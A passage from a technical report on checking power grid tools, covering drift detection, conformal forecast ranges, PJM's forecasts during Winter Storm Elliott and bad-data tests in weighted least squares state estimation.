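Wrong switch data are harder to detect, because a genuine change in the network looks much like an error. *Anomaly Detection in Power Grids via Context-Agnostic Learning* (Park and Pandey, 2024) describes a method that first removes the effect of known changes. It converts each measured flow into the flow that would have occurred with a reference network and reference loads, then compares the result with that line's history. Park and Pandey tested it on a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes, over 1,200 time steps with 20 planned network changes. At 20 random moments they also removed a line without giving the detector this information. When loads varied strongly, two earlier methods that did not correct for load gave many false alarms, while the new one still performed well. The method relies on linear approximations, so its reference case needs updating when conditions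 move far from it.

### New large loads and slow drift

A new data centre may permanently change the relation between weather and demand without making any single reading look unusual. Suppose load in the temperature example has a standard deviation of 400 megawatts and a data centre adds a steady 300. On a day when temperature and load would otherwise be average, load is 0.75 standard deviations high and d² is about 3, well below the threshold of 13.8. But after accounting for temperature, the standard deviation of load is normally only about 174 megawatts. For the average of seven daily readings it is about 66 megawatts, if the days are independent, so a lasting rise of 300 stands out after a week.

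Tests for drift compare a recent window of data with an older one. *An Overview of the Prospects and Challenges of Using Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of energy management in small grids, distinguishes data drift, a change in the data themselves, from concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Comparing inputs can reveal data drift at once. Concept drift shows up in the tool's errors, which can be calculated only after the outcome is known. That takes hours or days for a load forecast, and the flow on a line without a meter may never be known.

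*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) sets out how two error-based tests work. KSWIN compares the full spread of old and recent errors and reports drift if the largest gap between the two distributions exceeds a limit. ADWIN compares their averages and reports drift if the difference exceeds

ε = √(ln(4W/δ) / 2m),

where W is the total number of errors, δ sets the tolerance for false alarms, and m depends on the lengths of the two windows. With errors scaled from 0 to 1, two windows of 150 and a δ of 0.05, m is 75 and ε is 0.26. A forecast whose average error doubled from 0.10 to 0.20 would not trigger the test. With a year of earlier hourly errors for comparison, it would take about a month of new ones to detect that change.

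The published results are correspondingly weak. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026), ADWIN found on average 40 to 55 per cent of abrupt changes, depending on the type, but only 10 to 34 per cent of gradual ones. For gradual changes, at most one in ten of its alarms was correct. *AdaptLSTM* (2026) tried several tests on forecasts of cloud computing workloads in four drift scenarios. ADWIN and another common test, DDM, never flagged drift, and a third flagged it once. Updating the model every five steps without any test worked about as well as using the paper's own detector. Regular retraining may therefore be more useful for a forecasting tool than a standard drift test.

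Data centres that train AI models are a further difficulty because their behaviour can change completely every few days. Mishra, Delaree and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift*, studied measurements taken 30 times a second at one such 100-megawatt site. Their method splits the record into one-minute windows and calculates how strongly the current fluctuates at each frequency. It then compresses the result into a few numbers and looks for abrupt changes in them, with a penalty for each extra division. In a three-hour record it placed ten changepoints, which marked the start and end of all five bursts of activity, with no false divisions in the quiet periods. This result comes from a single short record at one site, and the method needs the complete record, so it cannot warn staff in real time. Engineers could still use it to sort their archive into types of behaviour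 and check which of these the learned tool's training data contain.

Such data may be scarce. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) found ten studies that tested data-driven load models against field records from utilities, but none of the records came from a data centre. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) notes that demand from AI data centres depends largely on factors that traditional load forecasts leave out, such as new hardware and competition between developers.

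But a utility knows about a large load before connecting it. NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026), a voluntary guideline, advises operators to include these loads in their forecasts before energisation and to obtain near-term forecasts and real-time telemetry from the facility. According to the guideline, some of these loads can change their demand by hundreds of megawatts within seconds, and many grow in stages over months or years. An operator can therefore enter each stage in a calendar and mark the affected tools as outside their tested conditions from that date, without waiting for a statistical test to detect the change.

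### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

An unfamiliar input does not always produce a wrong answer. *EvEMTBench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that detect and locate faults on power lines, includes cases from conditions outside the training data. In one comparison, the average error in locating a fault was 5.2 per cent of the line's length on these new cases, compared with 16.1 per cent on familiar ones. The new cases used one fixed operating condition and only five fault positions, so *EvEMTBench* cautions against reading the lower error as robustness.

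The reverse case, in which a model is wrong on inputs it has often seen, is more dangerous. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on every version of their grid, most of its answers were wrong. No detector of unfamiliar inputs will flag such errors, because the inputs are familiar.

A detector can also score an unfamiliar input as ordinary. Many detectors work on a model's internal features, the quantities it calculates to reach its answer, instead of the raw inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The classifier had never needed features that separate dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis distance on its features detected the dogs barely better than chance. Similarly, if a load forecasting model has learned to ignore humidity, a detector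 that uses its features could miss a faulty humidity sensor. Running a second detector on the raw inputs reduces this risk.

Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, tested whether detectors identify the inputs that do harm. A learned controller set generators, batteries and other equipment on a simulated local network of 907 nodes. Zhang exposed the controller to shifts including noisy and falsified measurements, load surges, solar dropouts and demand patterns from London households. Four standard detectors used the controller's internal features. Zhang's own method trained several copies of the neural network that predicts the results of an action and measured how much their predictions differed.

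The table gives two measures of detection. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores an unfamiliar input above a familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect (*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2026). The next column gives the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags when its limit is set to catch 95 per cent of unfamiliar ones. The last two columns give rank correlations between the detector's score and the harm done, where 0 means no relation.

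| Detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Correlation with lost performance | Correlation with extra limit violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between models | 0.971–0.986 | 5.8–7.8% | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Kernel density | 0.977 | 5.9% | −0.17 | 0.11 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.976 | 6.0% | −0.17 | 0.09 |
| Mixture of ellipses | 0.973 | 6.4% | −0.22 | 0.04 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.967 | 8.4% | −0.16 | 0.08 |

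All five measures separated unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones well, but the standard four did not help to judge which unfamiliar inputs would cause trouble. Disagreement between models did better, with a correlation of 0.61, but it still misjudged many cases. Zhang also used this disagreement to decide when to hand control to a conventional optimisation program. With the limit on disagreement set to miss one in ten of the seriously harmful calibration cases, the handover removed 94 per cent of the excess violation cost in critical cases, but it occurred in 76 per cent of the test episodes.

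## Judging load, wind and solar forecasts before the outcome is known

Checks on input data matter especially for a forecast, because staff have no measurement to compare it with when they use it. They can check even a poor state estimate against some working meters. If a Balancing Authority forecasts at ten in the morning what load will be at six the next evening, it will learn the error 32 hours later, but it has only a few hours to decide whether to start a power station that needs a day's notice.

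Whether or not R3 covers a forecast, staff who receive it can check how large its recent errors were, how far different models disagree, and how wide a range it gives around its central figure.

A forecast's recent error is the easiest evidence of its quality to produce. PJM reports it to its members every month, and Chen (2023), in *System Operations Report*, gave an average hourly error of 1.79 per cent for June 2023 and 2.82 per cent at the daily peak. Such figures reflect the weather that has just passed and show little about the worst errors. Dziho (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a training presentation for Texas RE, described simple models of ERCOT's hourly load with a mean absolute error of 480 megawatts and a root mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight, of 670. The second figure is 1.4 times the first, compared with 1.25 times for errors normally distributed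 around zero, so some errors were far larger than the typical one. The example also had no weather or holiday inputs, as Dziho pointed out, and an average error does not show that.

### Calibration and coverage

A forecast is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If it gives load a 10 per cent chance of exceeding 30,000 megawatts on each of 200 days, load should exceed that level on about 20 of them. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their forecast ranges, so calibrated 90 per cent ranges should have a coverage of about 90 per cent. The width of a range also matters, because a range of 15,000 to 45,000 megawatts would contain nearly every outcome but be useless for deciding which power stations to start.

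Some learned models produce a range directly. To find the level that load should exceed only 5 per cent of the time, engineers train the model with a penalty of 0.95 for each megawatt by which load exceeds its output, and 0.05 for each megawatt by which load falls short. If load exceeds the output in a share p of cases, raising the output by one megawatt removes an average penalty of 0.95p and adds one of 0.05(1 − p). The two are equal when p is 0.05. Training therefore moves the output towards the right level for the training data, but on new data the range may be too narrow, and nothing in the model's output will show this.

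### A range from 99 past errors

Split conformal prediction works with any forecasting model and sets the width of the range from the model's errors on data it was not trained on. Engineers train the model on one part of the archive, run it on n cases from a separate part, and record the absolute error in each case. They use the k-th smallest error as the distance from the forecast to each end of the range.

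To choose k, consider tomorrow's error together with the n past ones. If the cases are interchangeable and no two errors are equal, tomorrow's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. It is no larger than the k-th smallest past error exactly when its rank is k or lower, so

P(outcome inside the range) = k / (n + 1).

With 99 past errors and k = 90, the probability is 90/100, or 90 per cent. If the 90th smallest error is 1,400 megawatts and the forecast for this evening's peak is 28,000, the range is 26,600 to 29,400. In general, for a 90 per cent range, k is 0.9(n + 1) rounded up, where n is the number of past errors. With eight past errors, k is 9, but there is no ninth error, so a 90 per cent range needs at least nine past errors.

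The 90 per cent is an average over all the sets of 99 errors that the engineers might have drawn. If the errors are independent, the true coverage from any one set has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so a range labelled 90 per cent may cover 85 or 95 per cent of outcomes. Quadrupling the number of past cases roughly halves the standard deviation.

Balancing Authorities usually worry more about load above the forecast than below it, and they can get an upper limit by sorting the signed errors instead. With 99 values of actual load minus forecast, adding the 95th smallest to the forecast gives a level that load should stay below 95 per cent of the time. The errors should come from the forecast that staff actually used, so if they routinely adjust the model's figure by hand, the errors should be measured from the adjusted figure.

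### Exchangeability and the days that matter

The derivation assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of past and future days would not change the probability of any pattern of errors. Stratigakos, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-calibrated prediction sets for robust power system operations*, state the same condition for the guarantee. But Jonkers and Ziegel (2026), in *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts*, note that gradual drift and changes in the inputs routinely violate it. For example, the day of an arctic storm is not interchangeable with the 99 mild days before it.

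Average coverage can hide this failure. Suppose a utility's 90 per cent ranges cover 93 per cent of outcomes on 350 ordinary days and 20 per cent on 15 days of extreme weather. Coverage over the year is exactly 90 per cent, as intended, but load fell outside the range on 12 of the 15 days when the utility most needed them to be reliable.

The remedy is to measure coverage separately for each kind of day. Fifteen days are enough to reveal a failure this bad. If true coverage were 90 per cent and the days were independent, five or more misses in 15 would happen only about 1.3 per cent of the time. Days within one storm are not independent, so this figure is only approximate, but 12 misses would still be hard to attribute to chance. A utility can also calculate a separate range for extreme days if it kept at least nine of them out of the model's training data. With exactly nine, the 90 per cent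 range extends as far as the largest error.

Night hours inflate the measured coverage of solar forecasts, because forecast and output are both zero and every outcome falls inside the range. If half the hours in the record are dark and overall coverage is 90 per cent, coverage in daylight is only 80 per cent. Engineers should leave the night hours out. Smoke is harder to deal with, because errors from clear and cloudy days are a poor guide to errors on smoky ones. Smith (2024), in *Impacts from Smoke on Solar Generation and Load in PJM Interconnection's RTO*, described at least three episodes of wildfire smoke near the ground in PJM's area in summer 2023, which reduced solar output, lowered temperatures and altered load.

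A range centred on a wind forecast can be misleading because turbines shut down when the wind is too strong or the air too cold. In a gale, a group of wind farms forecast to produce 950 megawatts may produce close to that or almost nothing, and a range of 850 to 1,000 leaves out the second possibility. During the storm of December 2022, the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States, had to allow for such shutdowns. Its wind output fell from 17,900 megawatts on 22 December to 2,700 two days later, according to FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023).

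### Ranges that widen after a miss

Adaptive conformal methods drop the assumption that the future resembles the past and correct the range as outcomes arrive. In one simple version, the distance q from the forecast to each end of the range changes after every outcome:

new q = old q + γ × (miss − 0.1),

where "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it did not. With a step γ of 100 megawatts, each miss widens q by 90 and each success narrows it by 10. The two balance when one outcome in ten is a miss, which is the target.

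The method reacts only to past misses. If q is 1,400 megawatts and a storm brings errors of 3,200, q needs 20 misses in a row to catch up, which is nearly three weeks for a forecast of the daily peak. A step of 500 would need only four misses, but q would then shrink by 50 a day and take 36 days to return to 1,400. Catching up takes longer for a day-ahead forecast, because staff must issue tomorrow's range before today's evening peak.

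Li (2026) states in *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration* that, if no error can exceed B, the method guarantees a miss rate within (B/γ + 1)/M of the target over M forecasts. With B at 5,000 megawatts and γ at 100, that is 51/M, so it takes 510 forecasts to guarantee a miss rate within 10 percentage points of the target. Because the guarantee applies to the period as a whole, the ranges can meet it even if they are too wide for half the year and too narrow for the other half. Good coverage last quarter therefore does not guarantee good coverage tomorrow.

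Li also tested such ranges on electricity prices around dates when market rules changed. After Australia began settling its market every five minutes in October 2021, a fixed 90 per cent range covered only 51.5 per cent of the next 400 days. In Texas, after a market reform in December 2025, the standard adaptive method covered 89.7 per cent of 117 days. But the range it gave on the 50th day, if applied to the later days, would have missed 90 per cent coverage by about 8 percentage points. Two more elaborate adaptive methods would have missed by 19 and 34 points. Prices are more volatile than load, so these figures don't carry over directly to load forecasts, but for load too, good average coverage doesn't guarantee that the next range is reliable.

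When engineers know the date of a change, they can discard the older errors and start again. After a large simulated change, restarting brought coverage to within 3.5 points of 90 per cent on average by the 50th forecast, compared with 5.2 for the best of five adaptive methods. When nothing changed, restarting did worse, with a gap of 3.6 points against 1.7 for one of the adaptive methods. It therefore suits events whose date the utility knows, such as the connection of a very large data centre, better than it suits storms.

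In *EnergyMamba*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested forecast ranges for electricity consumption three to six hours ahead, using two years of data from a Florida county and one year each from New York and California. They checked whether the ranges from 15 existing models met the target of covering at least 90 per cent of outcomes. Three models met it in each Florida year, four in New York and five in California, but none met it in all four tests. This matters to anyone buying a learned forecast, because a range labelled 90 per cent often covers fewer outcomes than that.

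The paper's own model reached the target by combining a learned range with an adaptive correction based on the last 100 errors. A percentile of those errors sets the width, and each miss raises that percentile by 0.45 points. If storm errors are larger than all the ordinary ones, they determine the width after about seven misses in a row. That takes three and a half hours plus the forecast's lead time when readings come every half hour, which is fast enough to be useful, but it takes a week when there is only one peak a day.

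When Yu and colleagues replaced the adaptive correction with a standard one, the model missed the target on one of the Florida datasets even though its ranges were 24 per cent wider. The error of its central forecast also rose by 21 per cent, which changing only the ranges should not cause, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of the correction. Yu and colleagues also report that outcomes during hurricanes, heat waves and cold snaps fell inside the ranges "in most cases", which is encouraging but too vague to use as a test result for extreme weather.

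### How PJM and MISO blend and watch their forecasts

Disagreement between models can be measured without past outcomes, so in principle it can signal trouble before the first miss. Its value depends on how the operator blends its forecasts. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) describes PJM's practice as of July 2023. Starting six days ahead, PJM receives hourly weather forecasts for 28 weather stations from three vendors. It averages them, giving more weight to the vendors that have performed better, and feeds the result into a suite of load models trained on three years of data. It then combines the models' outputs into one forecast using a second weighted average. PJM updates the combined and individual forecasts every hour.

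For the next day's forecast, support staff then review the weather, recent errors and each model's known biases, recommend changes, and settle the final figure with the dispatchers. For holidays, they start at least two days ahead and study the errors from the same holiday in earlier years. PJM also retrains the models as rooftop solar, data centres and new appliances change how load varies with temperature.

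Averaging the vendors' weather forecasts first can hide disagreement that an operator could use as an indicator. If three equally weighted vendors forecast lows of 0, 8 and 16 degrees Fahrenheit, every load model receives 8 degrees, and the models may agree closely although the vendors do not. To measure the full disagreement, an operator would have to run the models separately on each vendor's forecast and record the spread in the results.

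Even the full spread does not reveal an error that all the forecasts share. After the December 2022 storm, an ERCOT vice president said the cold had come "deeper and quicker than the national weather models were forecasting", as S&P Global reported. Three vendors that rely on the same national models can all make the same error. EPRI's *Load Forecasting Initiative* describes weather models based on AI as an emerging alternative to those based on physics. An AI model would be less likely to share the physics-based models' errors, so adding one to the blend might make disagreement among the forecasts more informative.

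Operators also compare forecasts with their neighbours. PJM said in 2023 that at 03:30 each day it discussed expected peaks with several adjacent systems, including the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid across much of the central United States. PJM and MISO spoke again at 08:00 about load projections and reserves. FERC and NERC describe a daily 08:00 call that MISO holds with the operators in its area and with neighbouring Reliability Coordinators. These calls can show that one operator's forecast differs from the others, but they help less when all the neighbours make the same mistake. Before the storm, MISO told PJM that it did not expect capacity or reliability problems, but in the early hours of 23 December, load in MISO's southern region exceeded its forecast while power stations there were failing.

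### Winter Storm Elliott

Winter Storm Elliott crossed the eastern United States just before Christmas 2022. Temperatures in Charleston, West Virginia, fell by 42 degrees Fahrenheit on 23 December. Most of the worst-affected Balancing Authorities underestimated their peak demand, and Power Magazine reported day-ahead errors of up to 11.6 per cent for that day. Several utilities in the south-east cut more than 5,400 megawatts of customer load in total. PJM narrowly avoided doing the same.

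The table shows PJM's forecasts for the two worst days. The earliest figure comes from E&E News' *Why the U.S. needs a grid that's 'bigger than the weather'*, which put PJM's initial forecast for 23 December at 14 per cent below the outcome. The 05:45 forecast comes from Sotkiewicz's *Winter Storm Elliot PJM Performance*, which gives the error as 8.62 per cent. The values marked "about" are calculated from those percentages, and the rest are PJM's.

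| When PJM made the forecast | Peak of 23 December (MW) | Peak of 24 December (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Days in advance | about 117,000 | – |
| 22 December, before adjustment | 124,600 | – |
| 22 December, after adjustment | 127,000 | 124,000 (preliminary) |
| 23 December, 05:45 | – | 119,745 |
| Outcome | 136,010 | about 131,000 |

Dispatchers had a heat map of the weather forecasts, daily briefings on the storm, forecasting staff on site, and a load forecast that updated every hour. They knew the extreme weather made the forecast uncertain and scheduled extra reserves. But in PJM's account, the forecast for each day's peak is a single number with no range.

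Load on the morning of 23 December was below the forecast, so when the team turned to the forecast for the 24th, it concluded that the holiday was reducing load and would continue to do so. Instead, load climbed all day as the cold moved in, and the evening peak was 9,010 megawatts above the forecast, an error of 6.6 per cent.

Staff could not have predicted the miss on 23 December from recent forecast errors. According to FERC and NERC, PJM's error at the daily peak exceeded its 3 per cent target on only one day from 1 to 23 December, presumably the 23rd. A range based on the other days' errors would also have been too narrow. Adding 3 per cent to the forecast of 127,000 megawatts gives an upper end of 130,810, and the outcome was 5,200 megawatts higher. An adaptive range would have been no better for the 24th, because staff began that forecast before the evening's miss, when the latest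 outcomes were below the forecast.

Disagreement between PJM's models might have helped, but all of them were trained on the same three years and received the same averaged weather. The revisions are a more promising sign, because the forecast for the 23rd had risen by about 10,000 megawatts since the first version, and a forecast that keeps moving in one direction often moves further. PJM's seasonal planning also gave a reason to question the forecast. It expected a peak of 136,867 megawatts in a winter of normal weather, yet the forecast for a day of severe cold was almost 10,000 megawatts lower.

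Checking whether the inputs resembled the training data would have given the best warning. Most of the Balancing Authorities in the inquiry used three years of past loads. For one of them, the cold was three standard deviations below its normal December lows, and its models had no loads at such temperatures to learn from. Three years of data also contain few holiday weekends, and hardly any with severe cold. A detector that used temperature, how fast it fell and the holiday together could have flagged the forecast before anyone saw the load. The National Weather Service had issued an outlook of severe cold as early as 14 December, so there was time to act on the flag.

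Operators can't tell from such a flag how large the error will be. Some operators later reran their models with the actual temperatures and still got the load wrong, so the weather forecast was only part of the problem. One reason is that heating equipment runs continuously in a rapid freeze instead of switching on and off, and heat pumps fall back on electric resistance heating, which uses far more power. But PJM looked at heating statistics for its area and found no large shift to electric heating that would explain its error.

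Until better methods exist, adding a crude margin for error to forecasts may work best. FERC and NERC found that two utilities that did this, Louisville Gas and Electric/Kentucky Utilities and Santee Cooper, had the lowest average errors for 24 December. That evidence covers only two utilities on one day, and a permanent margin would make forecasts worse in normal weather. It makes more sense to add a margin only when the input check raises a flag, and to base its size on the errors in earlier storms.

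Generator failures, not the forecast error, were the main cause of PJM's emergency. PJM entered 23 December with about 158,000 megawatts of operating capacity, some 31,000 more than the forecast peak, so a 9,000-megawatt error alone would have been manageable. But by 08:00 the next morning, about 46,000 megawatts of generation had failed. A credible warning about load could still have helped, because PJM had not started any power stations that need long notice, and by the evening of the 23rd about 3,000 megawatts of that capacity could no longer start in time.

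### Changes since the storm

PJM's July 2023 report contained 30 recommendations. PJM and its members adopted them as action items and completed some before the following winter, according to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Recommendations* (2024). In October 2023, PJM also told its members that it was preparing to implement the federal inquiry's recommendations, according to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Info*.

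The inquiry urged operators to consider a wider range of outcomes for load, generator failures, fuel and neighbours' needs several days before extreme cold. FERC and NERC acknowledged that this might look like bringing the probabilistic methods of long-range planning into the control room, but they thought it justified because operators had repeatedly faced conditions very different from those they expected. Practice seems to have changed slowly. In November 2026, Stratigakos and colleagues wrote that system operators still often scheduled against a single forecast and then checked the schedule against possible equipment losses.

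The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) measures forecast uncertainty. Its *AI in Power Systems*, a summary of a September 2024 meeting of six system operators, gives AEMO's Forecast Uncertainty Measure as an example of machine learning in forecasting and in setting reserves. The link to reserves is important because staff can act on a forecast range only if they compare it with something, such as available capacity. If the upper end of this evening's demand forecast is 29,400 megawatts and available capacity is 29,000, they have a reason to start another power station now.

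Coverage, or how often the outcome falls inside the range, is not quite the right target for that decision. If capacity is 30,500 megawatts, a load of 30,000 falls outside the range but does no harm. Stratigakos and colleagues therefore sized their ranges by how often the resulting schedule would break an operating limit. In simulations of scheduling 15 minutes ahead on two test grids, these schedules generally came closer to the intended reliability and cost less than schedules based on coverage. The method still assumes that past and future cases are interchangeable, so it would need the same check for unfamiliar conditions in a storm like Elliott.

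## How a conventional state estimator shows that its result is poor

A well-metered grid supplies more readings than a state estimator needs, so staff can check the estimate against the surplus, which they can't do with a forecast. These checks miss some errors, and anyone who compares a learned estimator with a conventional one should know which ones.

### Fitting a state to the readings

The standard method, weighted least squares, starts from the measurement model

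z = h(x) + e,

where z is the list of meter readings, x is the state of the network, e is the list of meter errors, and h stands for the equations that give what each meter should read in a given state. The state consists of the voltage magnitude and phase angle at every bus, a bus being a point where lines, generators or loads connect. Differences in phase angle, the timing of the voltage wave, drive power along the lines. Once the program has x, it can calculate every flow, with or without a meter.

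Meter errors mean that no state fits all the readings exactly, so the program looks for the state with the smallest value of

J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ².

Each term in J is one meter's residual, the difference between its reading and the value that the state implies, divided by the meter's standard deviation σ and then squared. Accurate meters therefore count for more. A residual of 4 megawatts adds 4 to J if σ is 2 megawatts, but only 0.16 if σ is 10. Jolotia and Pareek (2026) point out in *State Estimation as In-context Tabular Prediction* that minimizing J gives the most likely state if the errors follow a normal distribution around zero and the standard deviations are right. A stuck meter breaks those assumptions, but the estimator still gives its reading the same weight as a healthy meter's.

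### Three meters on one flow

Suppose three meters measure the same flow and read 100, 102 and 130 megawatts, each with a standard deviation of 2. The flow is the only unknown, and because the weights are equal, J is smallest at the average, 110.7 megawatts.

| Meter | Reading (MW) | Residual (MW) | Contribution to J | Normalised residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | −10.7 | 28.4 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 102 | −8.7 | 18.8 | −5.3 |
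| 3 | 130 | +19.3 | 93.4 | +11.8 |

J comes to 140.7. If the meters were as accurate as their standard deviations imply, J would follow a chi-squared distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of readings minus the number of unknowns, which is two here. J would then average 2 and exceed 5.99 only 5 per cent of the time. The chi-squared test uses 5.99 as its limit, so this result fails by a wide margin.

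The test shows that something is wrong but not which meter is faulty. To find the meter, the program calculates normalised residuals by dividing each residual by its standard deviation. Each reading pulls the estimate towards itself, which shrinks its own residual. Here each reading makes up a third of the average, so the residual has two-thirds of the meter's variance, which is 4 × 2/3 = 2.67, and a standard deviation of 1.63. The residual of 19.3 therefore has a normalised value of 19.3 / 1.63 = 11.8.

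A common limit for a normalised residual is 3, and the residuals of all three meters exceed it because the bad reading has pulled the estimate away from the good ones. The program therefore removes only the worst reading and repeats the estimate. Without the third meter, the estimate is 101 and J falls by 140.2 to 0.5, below the limit of 3.84 for one degree of freedom. The fall in J equals the square of the removed reading's normalised residual.

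The test results depend heavily on the standard deviations that engineers enter. If they had entered 10 megawatts instead of 2, J would be 5.6 and the largest normalised residual 2.4. The same three readings would pass both tests, and the estimate would still be 110.7. An auditor who sees an acceptable J should ask where the standard deviations came from.

The chi-squared test is also less sensitive to a single bad meter in a large system. With 500 more readings than unknowns, J averages 500 and its 95 per cent limit is about 553. One bad meter with a normalised residual of 6 adds 36 to J, which typically leaves it near 535, inside the limit. The residual test would catch that meter, but it would also flag about three of every 1,000 good readings by chance. The chi-squared test gives false alarms too. If the estimator runs every five minutes, J would exceed its 95 per cent limit about 14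 times a day with nothing wrong.

### Convergence and observability

The three-meter problem needs no iteration, but the equations of a real network are curved. At each guess the program replaces them with a straight-line approximation, the matrix H, which records how much each reading would change for a small change in each part of the state. It then solves

G Δx = HᵀR⁻¹(z − h(x)), with G = HᵀR⁻¹H,

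where R contains the variances of the meters, and Δx is the step to the next guess.

Suppose the flow on a line is 1,000 × sin δ megawatts, where δ is the angle difference between its ends in radians. If the meter reads 500 megawatts and the program starts from zero, its steps are 0.5, 0.023 and 0.0002. With a tolerance of 0.001, it stops after the third step, at 0.5236 radians, or 30 degrees. If the meter reads 1,050 megawatts, no angle can produce that flow. The first five steps are 1.05, 0.37, 0.40, −0.33 and 0.68, and they never settle.

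Convergence is only limited evidence of quality, because it means that the program has found the best fit it can, and that fit may be bad if the readings are bad. The program produced the estimate of 110.7 megawatts without any numerical trouble.

The program also needs observability, meaning enough measurements in the right places to determine the state uniquely. Suppose two lines feed a town, with three meters on one and none on the other. The three readings outnumber the two unknown flows, but any value for the second flow fits them equally well. H then lacks full rank, so the equation for Δx has no unique solution.

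Jolotia and Pareek removed meters at random from a simulated grid of 118 buses. With half the meters gone, they still had 362 readings for 235 unknowns, but weighted least squares visibly failed, returning no estimate for any of their 100 test cases. On a 33-bus feeder, a local network without loops, they removed every reading at one bus and on the lines attached to it. The estimator still returned voltage angles, but they were less accurate than each bus's historical average, and the usual tests for bad data did not reveal the problem.

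The condition number of G measures how much small errors can grow when the program solves the equation. It stayed below 10¹³ whenever the simulated network was observable and exceeded 10³² whenever it was not, so almost any limit between those values would have separated the cases. These were clean simulations, and a real control room should find its own limit, but calculating and logging the number takes little computing.

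A state estimator can fail to converge even when it has enough meters. On an observable 70-bus feeder, weighted least squares converged in only 501 of 1,080 cases, and Jolotia and Pareek attribute the failures to numerical problems.

### The criteria that NERC has endorsed

The examples of R3 criteria in the guidance to TOP-010 correspond to these signals. NERC's *Real-time Assessment Quality of Analysis* (2019) gives more detailed suggestions for R3 and its counterpart for Reliability Coordinators. The ERO Enterprise (NERC and its regional bodies) has endorsed this document, so its compliance staff give deference to the examples in it. Operators may still use other methods, and the final judgement depends on the facts of each case.

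| Example in TOP-010's guidance | Signal in the estimator | Related criteria in the 2019 guidance | A fault that can leave the signal normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Whether the iteration settles | Non-convergence, number of iterations, time since the last solution | A bad reading that shifts the answer without stopping the iteration |
| Solution tolerance | Size of the last step | No separate criterion | A tolerance that engineers have set too loosely |
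| Mismatch with real-time data | Residuals and J | Performance index, bus mismatch, measurement anomalies, consistency check | A wrong reading that no other meter can contradict |
| None | Plausibility of the solved network | Abnormal voltages, number of islands | A wrong state with ordinary voltages |

The performance index is usually J or a scaled version of it. A bus mismatch is the difference between the power entering a bus and the power leaving it, which should be zero. Islands are parts of the network with no electrical connection between them, and an unexpected second island often means the model has a switch in the wrong position. NERC also lists the quality and refresh time of the input data, which overlaps with R1.

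None of these criteria has a set numeric limit. The guidance suggests comparing each criterion with its own history and issuing a warning when it is more than two standard deviations from its average, and a severe warning at more than three. This works well for sudden problems. But if the model has contained the same error since the history began, the error is part of the average, and the criterion will look normal for as long as the error remains.

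The guidance advises operators to watch several criteria and to consider combining them in one index, with a weight and a limit for each. Under the guidance, an operator also needs criteria for the backup tools it uses when the main estimator fails, and it remains responsible for the quality of any analysis that a third party supplies.

The document sorts analysis tools into eight categories. A learned estimator could count as a state estimator or an in-house application, and the category determines which checks NERC suggests. For in-house applications, NERC suggests checking that the servers work, the data arrive, and any transfer limit matches the operating guidelines. A learned estimator could pass all these checks and still give wrong voltages.

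### Errors that pass the tests

A conventional estimator is most prone to undetected errors where it has only one meter. With only the third meter from the earlier example, the estimate is 130, and both the residual and J are zero. With the first and third meters, the estimate is 115 and both normalised residuals have a size of 10.6, which shows that one reading is wrong but not which one. Identifying the wrong reading requires at least three readings.

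The extra readings can come from other lines. At a substation where four lines meet, with no generator or load, readings from three of them give the flow on the fourth. A reading can be checked only if the network equations connect it to others. Engineers call a reading critical if losing it would make part of the network unobservable, and a critical reading always has a zero residual, however wrong it is. The value that an operator assumes for a load without a meter is often critical, so the program needs it to solve but cannot check it.

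Operators can find critical readings in advance by removing each reading from the model in turn and checking whether the network is still observable. They can then mark the estimates that depend on critical readings as untested. The list of critical readings needs updating whenever a meter fails or a line goes out of service, because other readings may then become critical.

A leverage point is a reading with so much influence that the estimate stays close to it. Suppose three lines join two substations. The two long lines each carry 100 megawatts per degree of angle difference, and the short one carries 1,000. Each line has a meter whose error has a standard deviation of 10 megawatts. The true difference is 1.1 degrees, so the short line carries 1,100 megawatts, above its limit of 1,050, but its meter reads 1,000.

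The short line's meter has 98 per cent of the influence on the line's estimated flow. The program estimates an angle of 1.002 degrees and a flow of 1,002 megawatts, which is below the limit. The meter's reading is wrong by ten standard deviations, yet J is only 2.0, against a threshold of 5.99, and the largest normalised residual is 1.4. If one of the long lines' meters had read 100 megawatts low instead, J would have been 99.

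A wrong switch position makes h itself wrong, which is worse in one respect because the program may then reject a good reading. Suppose two identical lines run from a power station to a town. A breaker on line B has opened, so line A carries all 600 megawatts, 100 above its limit, but the model still has B in service. A meter on A reads 600. Line B has no working meter. Two other meters, one at the station and one in the town, measure the total flow and also read 600. The errors of all three meters have a standard deviation of 10 megawatts.

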